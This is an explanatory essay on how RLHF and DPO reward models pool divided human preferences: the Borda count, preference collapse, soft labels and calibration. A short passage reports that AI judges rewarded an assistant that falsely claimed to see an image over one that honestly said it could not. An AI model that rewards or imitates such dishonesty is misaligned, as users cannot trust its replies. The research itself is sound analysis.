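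The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so a contested question doesn't always produce a mismatch. If both camps on assisted dying care equally, the answer preferred by the 55-to-45 majority also has the higher average utility. But if the minority cares more than 1.22 times as much (55 divided by 45), its answer has the higher average utility. With an 80-to-20 vote, the minority would have to care more than four times as much. When the vote is closer, a smaller difference in how much the camps care is enough for the pooled score to favour the answer with the lower average utility.

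### How a third answer changes the order of two others

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers annotators compare it with. Suppose the assisted-dying data also contains refusals to discuss the subject. The 55 annotators who prefer the yes-leaning answer rank the no-leaning answer second and a refusal last. The 45 who prefer the no-leaning answer rank a refusal second and the yes-leaning answer last, because they consider it dangerous.

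All annotators now prefer the no-leaning answer to a refusal, while only 55% prefer the yes-leaning answer to one. If refusals make up more than 10% of the sampled answers, and the other two share the rest equally, the no-leaning answer has the higher Borda count. If all three are equally common, its fitted margin over the yes-leaning answer is about 0.53, which predicts that 63% of annotators prefer it. The actual share is still 45%, since no annotator has changed their preference between the two original answers.

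In an example by Shirali and colleagues, an even smaller change is enough. Two equally common types of user disagree about which of two answers is better, and both rank a third answer in the middle. Raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, with the switch at about 3.7%. It takes so little because the two answers start out almost tied, at 50.2% to 49.8%.

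To see whether this could happen with real opinions, they analysed 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top option for 136 (9%). For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough to change the ranking.

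These figures show that the necessary patterns of opinion occur outside invented examples, but they don't measure how often reward models are affected. The researchers inferred the values from multiple-choice answers, using a model of how people choose. The questions also didn't ask people to judge an assistant's replies. One asked how likely respondents were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, which is more a fact about the respondent than a preference between answers.

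In RLHF, the alternatives are usually whatever answers a language model generates. Stanford's textbook chapter warns that developers may oversample some kinds of answer, such as longer or more controversial ones. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem, because a model might phrase the same refusal in a dozen ways and each version would count as another alternative. As a remedy, Halpern and colleagues describe giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the set. The ranking then depends instead on how developers choose to measure resemblance.

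### Direct preference optimisation and the medium-length summary

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains no separate reward model, but it still follows the Borda count. It treats the change in an answer's probability as a reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained assistant's probability to the starting model's. It fits these implied rewards to the comparisons with the same loss used for a reward model. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO raises an answer's probability more the higher its Borda count. Stanford's chapter makes the stronger claim that the increases are proportional to the Borda counts, but its derivation supports only the order.

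Shirali and colleagues use summary length to show how a middling option can win. Three types of user are equally common and give these rewards:

| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average reward. But if users choose noisily by the Bradley-Terry formula, the medium summary has the highest Borda count, although no type of user strongly favours it. The researchers call this "mediocrity promotion".

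The medium summary wins narrowly, by about 0.502 to 0.499. The reward margin is 0.013, so even with β at 0.1, a trained assistant that started out equally likely to write each kind of summary would write medium ones only 36% of the time. The medium summary would lose if the strong preferences were worth 4.3 instead of 4, and it would win on average reward too if they were worth less than 3.

The effect is much larger when users are more decisive. If everyone always chose the summary they valued more, the medium one would beat each of the others by 67% to 33%. But two-thirds of users would then prefer it in each comparison, so it isn't obvious that choosing it would be a mistake.

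Shirali and colleagues also trained a language model on simulated choices by users who liked long, short or mid-length text. An ordinary pooled reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, and DPO did so for 67.4%. Pooled training can therefore rank most pairs sensibly when tastes differ, at least on pairs like these. Its errors matter more if they fall mostly on contested questions, and a test based on length can't show whether they do.

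### The incentive to misreport

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by voting dishonestly. On assisted dying, 55 annotators favour the yes-leaning answer. When the data contains equal numbers of all three answers, that answer loses because everyone ranks the no-leaning answer above a refusal. If 36 of the 55 falsely claimed to prefer the refusal to the no-leaning answer, the yes-leaning answer would come first again, even if they still compared the yes-leaning and no-leaning answers honestly.

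Switching to another voting rule wouldn't remove the problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty, which follows from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s. The incentive to be dishonest may be weaker if voters don't know one another's preferences or which rule will apply.

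Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. A method can protect against this by always making honesty the best policy, but without further assumptions it can't then guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility, where k is the number of annotators.

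Their result about a single annotator applies to a method that estimates each person's rewards separately, not to ordinary pooled training. In pooled data, one annotator among thousands has little influence. Paid annotators also rarely know what they are being compared with, and may not care which answer wins. The incentive is more worrying when feedback comes from users or organised groups who have a stake in what the assistant tells people about topics such as assisted dying.

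### Is the Borda count a bad rule?

Voting theorists take the Borda count seriously. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the combined order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two. According to Stanford's chapter, the Borda count meets a weaker version, in which the result can also depend on how many other options each voter places between them.

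That dependence has an advantage, because the distance between two options in someone's ranking can indicate how strongly they prefer one to the other. Suppose students rank ten answers instead of two. High-income students put the Pell Grant answer fifth and its rival fourth, while low-income students put the grant answer first and the rival last. On average, the grant answer beats 5.8 of the other nine answers and the rival beats 4.8, so the Borda count favours the grant answer. The failure in the original example arose partly because students had only two answers to compare.

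Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over polarising ones. Critics reply that it can favour bland ones. A tendency to compromise might be welcome on a contested question, but the rule doesn't guarantee that a compromise answer will win. Suppose the assisted-dying data contains a balanced answer in place of the refusal, and each camp ranks its own answer first and the balanced one second. The yes-leaning answer still wins, with a Borda count of 0.53 against 0.50 for the balanced answer and 0.47 for the no-leaning one.

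Average utility is also a debatable standard of comparison. The +1.2 in the Pell Grant example is meaningful only if one unit matters as much to a rich student as to a poor one, and no vote can establish that. Shirali and colleagues use average reward as their goal, but acknowledge that the choice is a social and political question. The Borda count also compares people, because it treats one step in any person's ranking as equal to one step in anyone else's. That is hard to defend when one step takes up a moment of some students' attention and takes away others' chance of affording college.

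Researchers disagree about how much average utility pooled training loses. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses how badly alignment methods can do at satisfying users on average. Halpern and colleagues summarise one result as follows. When training has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best achievable average utility can exceed that of the Borda winner by a factor that grows at least in proportion to η, a measure of how reliably annotators choose the answer they value more. But no method given one anonymous comparison per annotator can guarantee a factor below about η/2. Much of the loss therefore comes from the data, and no method can recover average utility from anonymous comparisons alone.

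*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its subtitle. The paper focuses on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the model would write before RLHF. This mismatch depends on how the answers are sampled, which developers can partly control.

The Borda count may therefore be defensible, but developers didn't choose it for its merits as a voting rule. They adopted the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a shared scale of quality from noisy judgements, and fitting that model to pooled preferences produces the Borda count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the result a hidden social welfare function, meaning an unstated rule for weighing people's interests against each other. It adds that DPO has no theory of whose preferences should count.

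Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is the only rule based on points for rank that can be computed from pairwise vote shares, but that some other kinds of rule, including the Copeland rule, can be computed from them too. Halpern and colleagues also discuss maximal lotteries, which can assign probabilities to several answers when majority preferences run in a circle. A different voting rule can change the winner without revealing that the vote was close. On assisted dying, for example, a maximal lottery between the yes-leaning and no-leaning answers would always pick the one with 55% support.

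In an election, officials publish the count, which shows how large the losing side was. A reward model produces only scores, and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, training leads the assistant to give the top-scoring answer every time. As *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out, an assistant that always gives the same answer can't convey a lack of consensus. Developers also can't reliably recover the votes from the scores. In the example with refusals, reading the score margin as a vote share would suggest that 63% of annotators preferred the no-leaning answer, when 55% had chosen the other one.

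## Why the reward looks certain where annotators are split

A reward model trained only on the individual votes for the assisted-dying pair would give it a reward margin of about 0.20, which correctly reflects a close vote. That margin can grow before the assistant is trained on it if developers replace the votes with a majority label, or if the reward model applies to this pair what it learned from others.

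### How a close vote gets a large margin

A majority label makes the pair count as unanimous, so every training step on it pushes the margin up.

The other pairs matter because a reward model scores every answer with the same parameters. As an extreme case, suppose a model can detect only which of two answers is more detailed. In half of its training pairs, 99% of annotators prefer the more detailed answer because the other omits something important. The rest resemble the assisted-dying pair, in which the yes-leaning answer happens to be more detailed and 55% prefer it. The model has to give all these pairs the same margin, and the loss is lowest when the share it predicts will prefer the more detailed answer equals the average vote share, 77%. That corresponds to a margin of 1.21, about six times what the model would learn from the contested pairs alone and about a quarter of what it would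 learn from the settled pairs alone.

So a contested pair can get a large margin even if developers keep every vote. If they kept only the majority label, the more detailed answer would win every pair, and the margin would grow without limit. The model could also give the less popular answer a higher reward. If the no-leaning answer to the assisted-dying question were the more detailed one, its reward would be about 1.21 higher, because the votes on one pair hardly affect the average.

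Real reward models detect far more than how detailed an answer is. They can recognise that a prompt is about assisted dying, and if trained on enough moral questions that split annotators almost evenly, they could learn to score opposing answers almost equally. But such questions seem to be rare in ordinary preference data, while answers that differ in length and layout are common.

### What a small margin can mean

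Even an accurate margin of 0.20 is ambiguous. At least three populations of annotators would produce it, and a developer who knew which one had voted would want the assistant to behave differently in each case.

| How the 55–45 vote arose | What a developer might conclude |
|---|---|
| Everyone finds the answers almost equally good, with a slight lean to the first | Either answer will do |
| 55 people firmly prefer the first answer and 45 firmly prefer the second | The assistant should perhaps present both positions |
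| 10 people firmly prefer the first answer and 90 choose at random | The vote says little, so ask people who have a view |

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trace the ambiguity to the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each judgement as the answer's score plus random noise and assumes the noise has the same spread for every answer. The model can't give a divisive answer a wider spread than a bland one, so it can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two answers' scores. Training on exact vote shares doesn't change this.

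A large margin doesn't reliably show that annotators agreed, either. It can come from a near-unanimous vote, but also from a majority label on a split vote, a single annotator's choice or, as in the example about detail, training on other pairs.

### Margins on agreed and divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give smaller margins to pairs that divide annotators. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on either MultiPref or HelpSteer2. One version was trained on majority labels and another on every individual vote. They evaluated the models on 500 held-out pairs from MultiPref and 576 from HelpSteer2.

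For each pair they converted the margin into a probability, namely the predicted chance that an annotator prefers whichever answer the model scored higher. The lowest possible value is therefore 0.5. These are the averages:

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better answer | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
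| Most annotators saw a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| All pairs | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

On MultiPref, the models were about as confident about the 178 diverging pairs as about the 127 agreed ones. The differences, about 0.01 in either direction, are too small to be meaningful in samples of this size. On HelpSteer2, the models were slightly less confident about the diverging pairs, by 0.03 to 0.04.

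The models were less confident about ties, giving them clearly smaller margins. A small margin from these models is therefore a better sign that two answers are about equally good than that people disagree about them. In both datasets, the models were also more confident about pairs where annotators had strong preferences on both sides than about diverging pairs in general. One plausible reason is that the answers in such pairs differ in an obvious way, such as length, which can both provoke strong opinions and change the score.

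The pattern also appears without the Bradley-Terry loss. For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained models to predict the 1-to-5 helpfulness score that annotators gave each answer. When the models were trained on aggregated scores, the predicted gap between two answers averaged 0.81 points on pairs where annotators agreed, 0.71 on pairs where they diverged, and 0.83 on pairs with strong preferences on both sides.

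Larger models did not do better either. The team tested two public reward models on MultiPref, Skywork's with 27 billion parameters and Nvidia's Nemotron with 70 billion. Small margins from Skywork's model identified strongly divided pairs no better than chance, and Nemotron tended to give those pairs larger margins than the rest.

### Calibrated on average, but not for divided pairs

In theory, a model trained on every vote should predict vote shares, and on average the models in this experiment came close. The MultiPref model trained on every vote had an average confidence of 64.7%, and its rankings matched 64.8% of annotators' judgements. The version trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 76.2% but matched only 66.3%. The comparison is rough because ties complicate the accuracy figures, but it suggests that keeping every vote removed most of the overconfidence.

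A reward model trained on pooled preference data didn't learn which pairs divided annotators. It has no votes for a new pair, so it has to predict them from the text. If it can't tell which pairs will divide people, it minimizes the loss by giving the same intermediate confidence to pairs people agree on and pairs that divide them.

The two versions therefore fail in different ways. Four annotators judged each MultiPref pair, and at least one dissented on each diverging pair, so the more popular answer had at most 75% of the votes. The version trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 79.8% on these pairs, which is too high whatever the exact votes were. The version trained on every vote averaged 66.3%, which could be about right. Its flaw is that it was no more confident about pairs on which nobody dissented.

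Annotator mistakes can explain only part of this result. Some diverging pairs are surely ordinary pairs on which someone made a mistake, and no model could or should treat those differently. But reward models that predict a range of scores can partly separate diverging pairs from the rest using the same text, so the text must contain some sign of division that the ordinary models' margins didn't reflect.

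### AI judges name winners too

Developers also use language models as judges, for example to compare two versions of an assistant. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the same kinds of pairs, using the instructions from a popular benchmark, and counted how often it picked a winner instead of a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed pairs, but in only 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators considered tied. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often in diverging pairs (57.3%) than in agreed ones (64.6%).

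The judge may be right to name a winner, since three of the four annotators may have preferred that answer. But its choices also followed a pattern, which is a bigger problem. On diverging pairs where one answer complied with a request from Anthropic's harm dataset and the other refused, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both answers refused, the judge favoured refusals that suggested a solution or professional help, while flat statements of inability lost 71% of the time. If a developer decides that an assistant should refuse whenever people disagree about a request's safety, the judge would therefore score the assistant lower for following that policy consistently.

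Asking for clarification can also lower a reply's score. On a set of underspecified prompts, replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and replies that asked what the user meant averaged 6.94. This suggests that a judge wouldn't necessarily mark down an answer to the assisted-dying question for presenting both positions.

The researchers also looked at the 50 prompts that one of their reward models had ranked as the most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. In 21 of them, some assistants complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. In six others, an assistant asked for clarification, and that assistant lost in five. Some of these verdicts look plainly wrong. For example, one user linked to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution. An assistant that said it couldn't view images scored 3,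 while one that thanked the user for the image and went ahead scored 8.

### Preference collapse

Training an assistant on these rewards can turn a small majority among annotators into a near-certain choice by the assistant. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for cases in which the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. In the paper's simplest example, 51% of annotators prefer one answer and the reward model represents this split perfectly, but an assistant trained only to maximise reward gives that answer every time.

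The penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps a small reward margin from becoming a near-certain choice only if the penalty is strong enough. With the penalty's weight β at 0.1, an assistant that began with even odds between two answers would give the higher-scored one more than 99% of the time at any margin above 0.46. A vote of 62 to 38 would justify such a margin. The model trained on every vote had an average confidence of 66.3% on diverging MultiPref pairs. This corresponds to a margin of 0.68, at which the assistant would give the favoured answer about 99.9% of the time.

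Xiao and colleagues were more interested in a second cause, the starting model's bias. The penalty preserves this bias, so even with a perfect reward model and a β of 1, training reproduces the annotators' split only if the starting model is neutral. Suppose the starting model gives the yes-leaning answer on assisted dying 90% of the time. Its odds are 9 to 1, and training multiplies them by 55/45, which raises the share to 92%. If it starts at 10%, it ends at 12%, even though 55% of annotators prefer the yes-leaning answer.

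To see how strong such leanings are, the researchers used two small models to generate two responses to each prompt, then compared how likely the starting model was to write each one. Its preference for one response over the other was often close to 0 or 100%. But this measure compares two exact texts rather than two points of view. As the researchers note, the probability of an exact text shrinks rapidly with its length, so a long response can seem almost impossible compared with a short one. A model could show extreme preferences on this measure and still argue for each side of a question equally often.

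Their remedy is to replace the penalty with a bonus for varied output. In theory, the assistant then gives each answer with a probability proportional to e raised to its reward, which for the assisted-dying pair means 55% and 45%. In practice, this produced some broken text, such as one word repeated hundreds of times, so they limited the change to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model. For Llama-2-7B, the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 would be a perfect match. But the method can only reproduce what the reward model has learned, so if the assisted-dying pair has a margin of 1.21, the target becomes 77% instead of 55%.

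### How much training narrows answers

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) observed a collapse under controlled conditions. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that favours individual autonomy and one that favours the group. They trained models towards one side, using RLHF, DPO or plain imitation of the chosen answers. In most runs the training data always favoured the same side. Majority labels would produce such data from 55-to-45 votes that all leaned the same way.

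With imitation, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions, even on topics left out of the training. All three methods also made the models worse at taking the other side on request. Mostly, the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view; less often, they identified it but chose the trained side anyway. A little extra training on identifying the requested view restored much of the ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged. An assistant that leans towards one view of assisted dying might similarly become worse at explaining the other view when a user asks. However, the experiment isolates one pressure, and deployed assistants learn from many objectives at once.

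In measurements across ordinary training stages, much of the narrowing occurs before RLHF. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, asked models to answer World Values Survey questions as particular respondents from 12 countries would, and compared the spread of their answers with that of the real respondents' answers. A value of 1 means the two spreads are equal.

| Training stage of one 70-billion-parameter model | Spread relative to people |
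|---|---|
| Before any instruction training | 1.22 |
| After learning from example answers | 0.59 |
| After DPO on preference data | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.60 |

Almost all the loss of variation came when the model learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Some of the lost variation was probably noise. Before either kind of training, the model's answers varied more than people's did, and they matched individual respondents slightly less often than always choosing each question's most common answer would have. Their spread therefore didn't accurately reflect public opinion.

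Preference training can still narrow opinions further, depending on its data. When Ziaei applied more DPO on the survey responses themselves, the share of respondents the model matched rose by 8 percentage points, but the spread fell from 0.64 to 0.50. For Nigeria it fell to 0.11. Sampling the answers more randomly raised the overall spread only to 0.51.

Reward models may reinforce the habit in other ways. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a comparison of 105 language models, cites a study of 26,000 open-ended queries. In that study, models repeated themselves and one another, and reward models and AI judges preferred the most common outputs.

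*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports that post-training makes models better at estimating how a population's opinions are distributed, while their own answers become less varied. An assistant might correctly report that the public is split over assisted dying and still favour the same side whenever someone asks for its view.

The narrowing is also partly reversible. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), three of four small models gave the same answers to survey questions too often. Training on people's responses brought the variety closer to the human level, and larger sets of responses brought it closer still.

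## Soft labels: training on the vote share

A soft label is a training target equal to the vote share. If 55 of 100 annotators prefer the yes-leaning answer on assisted dying, that answer's majority label is 1 and its soft label is 0.55. Developers can use soft labels with the same kind of reward model, and need only several votes per pair and a rule for ties. Fang and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each answer.

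Label smoothing also softens labels, but by the same amount for every pair, so the labels don't show which pairs divided people. It replaces every 1 with a slightly lower number, such as 0.9, to stop a model from becoming overconfident. With 0.9, the best margin is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, whether the pair split 55 to 45 or 99 to 1. Soft labels give those two pairs margins of 0.20 and 4.60.

### The same loss as training on every vote

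As before, the average logistic loss over a pair's votes is:

−p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(m))

A soft label replaces the usual target of 0 or 1 with the vote share, p. This gives the same loss as recording each vote separately and averaging the losses. With votes of three to one and a margin, m, of 1, for example, both losses are 0.56. Training on soft labels is therefore equivalent to training on every vote if each pair has the same number of votes. If the numbers differ, separate records give more weight to pairs with more votes, and the two methods match only if developers weight each soft label by its number of votes.

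The equivalence depends on the loss. If training instead minimised the absolute gap between the predicted probability and each vote, the best prediction for a 55-to-45 pair would be 1, the same as with a majority label. With a soft label, the best prediction would still be 0.55.

The logistic loss can't fall to zero on a divided pair. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into the entropy of the votes, which training can't change, and the distance between the votes and the prediction. For a 55-to-45 vote, the minimum loss is 0.688, while a model that scores both answers equally has a loss of 0.693. Predicting a close vote exactly therefore reduces the loss very little.

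### From finding the truth to predicting the votes

Early researchers collected repeated judgements to find the right answer. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for combining conflicting medical assessments of patients. As Xu and Jurgens explain, the method assumes that each item has one hidden true label and each annotator makes errors at some rate, then estimates the labels and error rates together.

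The method estimates the probability that an answer is correct, not the share of people who prefer it. That makes sense for a diagnosis, but on a contested question it treats the smaller camp as mistaken. If every annotator were right 70% of the time, and two answers on assisted dying were equally likely to be right before the vote, a 55-to-45 split would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1 in favour of the first answer.

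In 2015 Aroyo and Welty challenged the assumption of a single truth. In 2019 Peterson and colleagues trained image classifiers on the distribution of people's labels for each picture. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) cites that work as evidence that human uncertainty can make classifiers more robust.

Since 2021 researchers have also compared methods in a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements. The first covered six datasets of text and images, and the second, in 2023, focused on subjective judgements such as whether a text is offensive. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third, in which 15 teams worked on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and another was to predict each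 annotator's label.

The three best systems at predicting distributions all predicted individual annotators' labels first and then combined them. On the irony dataset, the winning system's predicted shares were still off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave every item the same distribution. None of the datasets contained comparisons between an assistant's answers, and every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data.

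### How little four votes reveal

Some of that 21-point error probably comes from the labels, because items in the irony dataset had only about five votes each. If the true share were 30%, a model that predicted exactly 30% would still miss a five-vote label by 17 points on average. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) fits sets of reward functions to vote shares and points out that errors measured against a few sampled votes are biased for this reason.

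If MultiPref's four annotators per pair are a random sample of a larger population, these are the chances of each result:

| True split in the population | All four agree | Three to one | Two to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 70–30 | 25% | 49% | 26% |
| 90–10 | 66% | 30% | 5% |

An evenly divided question gets a unanimous vote one time in eight, and a 90-to-10 question gets a split vote 34% of the time. A three-to-one vote is especially uninformative, because it is almost equally likely for the questions in the first two rows.

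The problem is worse when contested questions are rare. Suppose that 10% of pairs divide the population evenly and the other 90% divide it 90 to 10. If a developer collected every pair on which four annotators disagreed in order to study contested questions, 78% of the collected pairs would be ones that divide the population 90 to 10.

The standard error of a vote share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of votes. For an evenly divided pair, this is 25 percentage points with four votes, 10 with 25 votes and 5 with 100. So if the 100 annotators in the assisted-dying example were a sample of the public, their 55-to-45 vote wouldn't establish which answer the public prefers. It would take about 400 votes for a 55% share to be two standard errors above 50%.

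### Why noisy soft labels can still work

Much of this noise averages out because a reward model learns from many similar pairs. The expected value of each soft label equals the true share, so training pushes the prediction towards that share even if each pair has only a few votes.

Majority labels don't have this property. Suppose a model treats a large group of pairs as alike, and the annotator population splits 55 to 45 on each one. If five annotators vote on each pair, the more popular answer wins the majority vote on 59% of pairs, so the model learns a margin of 0.38 instead of 0.20. With 101 annotators per pair, it wins on 84% of pairs, and the margin grows to 1.69. Collecting more votes therefore exaggerates the margin more if developers then reduce them to a majority label.

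Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple classifier. Majority labels inflate its scores by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of votes per item, while training on every vote recovers the correct scale. Training on every vote also makes the estimates more precise if the assumed formula for how people vote is correct. If the formula is wrong, majority labels can rank items more reliably, because their errors keep shrinking as votes are added and the errors from training on every vote may not.

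The proof assumes that all annotators apply the same underlying rule and differ only through noise. It is therefore a strong argument for soft labels when annotators make mistakes, but it doesn't cover two groups of annotators who apply opposite rules.

### More votes or more pairs

Votes cost money, and a developer who buys four votes on one pair gives up three votes on other pairs. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) analyses part of this choice. It shows that finer feedback and single yes-or-no votes lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, but finer feedback helps when the number of pairs is limited. However, that comparison holds the number of pairs fixed, not the number of votes.

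A fixed number of votes usually gives a better estimate of an average when the votes are spread over more pairs. Suppose the true vote share on some type of question varies from pair to pair, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points. One vote on each of 400 pairs estimates the mean with a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.0 points for four votes on each of 100 pairs.

With only one vote per pair, developers can't tell whether annotators would split 80 to 20 on every pair or agree unanimously on each one, with four-fifths of the pairs going in one direction. A second vote on each pair would reveal the difference, because two annotators would disagree on 32% of the pairs in the first case and none in the second. A sensible compromise might be to buy one vote on most pairs and dozens on a small sample, especially for subjects where developers expect annotators to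 disagree.

### What soft labels improve in other tasks

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on three classification tasks: whether one sentence follows from another (100 annotators per item), how polite a text is (about 7), and what a photograph shows (50). They trained small classifiers on the same items with each kind of label. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' distribution in all three tasks, reducing the distance by 13%, 16% and 32%. The average of these reductions is 20%, although the paper's abstract gives it as 32%. Accuracy rose from 52% to 55% on the sentence task and was practically unchanged on the other two.

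The classifiers were less successful at recognising which new items would divide people. On the sentence task, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement more than doubled, from 0.13 to 0.28, but remained weak even with 100 votes per item. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, similarly found that models trained on soft labels were only slightly better at picking out contested comments than a simple method based on word frequencies.

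Collecting more votes can also correct wrong labels, which makes the effect of soft labels harder to isolate. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects by having about six people relabel each image in a set of digits. They then trained models on the original labels, the new majority labels and soft labels from the same votes. On handwritten digits that divided annotators, soft labels raised accuracy by about one to four points over the new majority labels. The researchers consider the larger benefit to be better-calibrated predictions on difficult images.

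Soft labels may also help a model find disputed cases that a majority vote would erase. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers arguments that leave a premise unstated. Annotators disagreed most on the subtlest of these, and the share of them that a model found rose from 61% to 71% with soft labels. The training objective changed too, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

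### One number for two kinds of split

A soft label doesn't record why the votes divided, and it can mix disagreement between people with doubt within each person. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes the option of asking annotators for probabilities instead of votes. Two annotators' probabilities average 0.5 if each reports a 50% chance that an answer is better, or if one is certain that it's better and the other is certain that it's worse.

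Even with soft labels, a reward model can represent a split vote only as a small margin between the two answers' scores, as if they were nearly equal in quality. This can also cause errors on other pairs.

Suppose two equal camps disagree about the yes-leaning and no-leaning answers on assisted dying, and the data also contains a clumsier version of the yes-leaning answer. Ninety per cent of annotators prefer the original to the clumsy version. But both camps care more about the position than the prose, so the no-leaning answer splits them evenly against either version. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores give these predictions:

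| Comparison | Soft label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original yes-leaning over no-leaning | 50% | 64% |
| Original yes-leaning over clumsy version | 90% | 76% |
| No-leaning over clumsy version | 50% | 64% |

Every prediction is 14 points off, even though every soft label is exactly right. If everyone had considered the two original answers equally good, 90% would have preferred the no-leaning answer to the clumsy version, and one set of scores would have fitted all three pairs perfectly. A single score per answer can represent two answers of nearly equal quality, but not a split between two camps with opposing preferences.

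### Tests on preference data

Fang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on soft and majority labels from three datasets of human votes, and on a fourth dataset whose votes came from other reward models. They tested the models on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark based on people's preferences. They reported accuracy and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

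Some of their RewardBench results, for models of different sizes, were:

| Training data and model size | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, majority | Brier, soft | Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion parameters | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| MultiPref, 3 billion | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
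| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| HelpSteer3, 1 billion | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| HelpSteer3, 3 billion | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |

Neither kind of label is consistently more accurate. The results come without margins of error, and one of the soft-label models did worse than guessing, so any single row is weak evidence.

The case for soft labels is stronger on calibration, at least for MultiPref. On PPE-P, the three MultiPref models trained on majority labels had Brier scores between 0.275 and 0.295, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The three trained on soft labels scored between 0.234 and 0.248, slightly better than that baseline. The pattern did not hold for HelpSteer2, where the two kinds of label tied for the smallest model and majority labels did better for the largest (0.235 versus 0.248).

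These tests may understate the difference between soft and majority labels, because the researchers discarded pairs with tied votes. A tied pair has no majority label, but its soft label of 0.5 would have trained the model to score both responses similarly. The benchmarks also don't check whether a model predicts how annotators would split on a particular pair.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing that. They trained some models on every vote, in effect using soft labels, and measured how well a small margin identified pairs with strong preferences on both sides. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, soft labels scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, while majority labels scored 0.458 and 0.482. A small margin therefore didn't indicate division even with soft labels.

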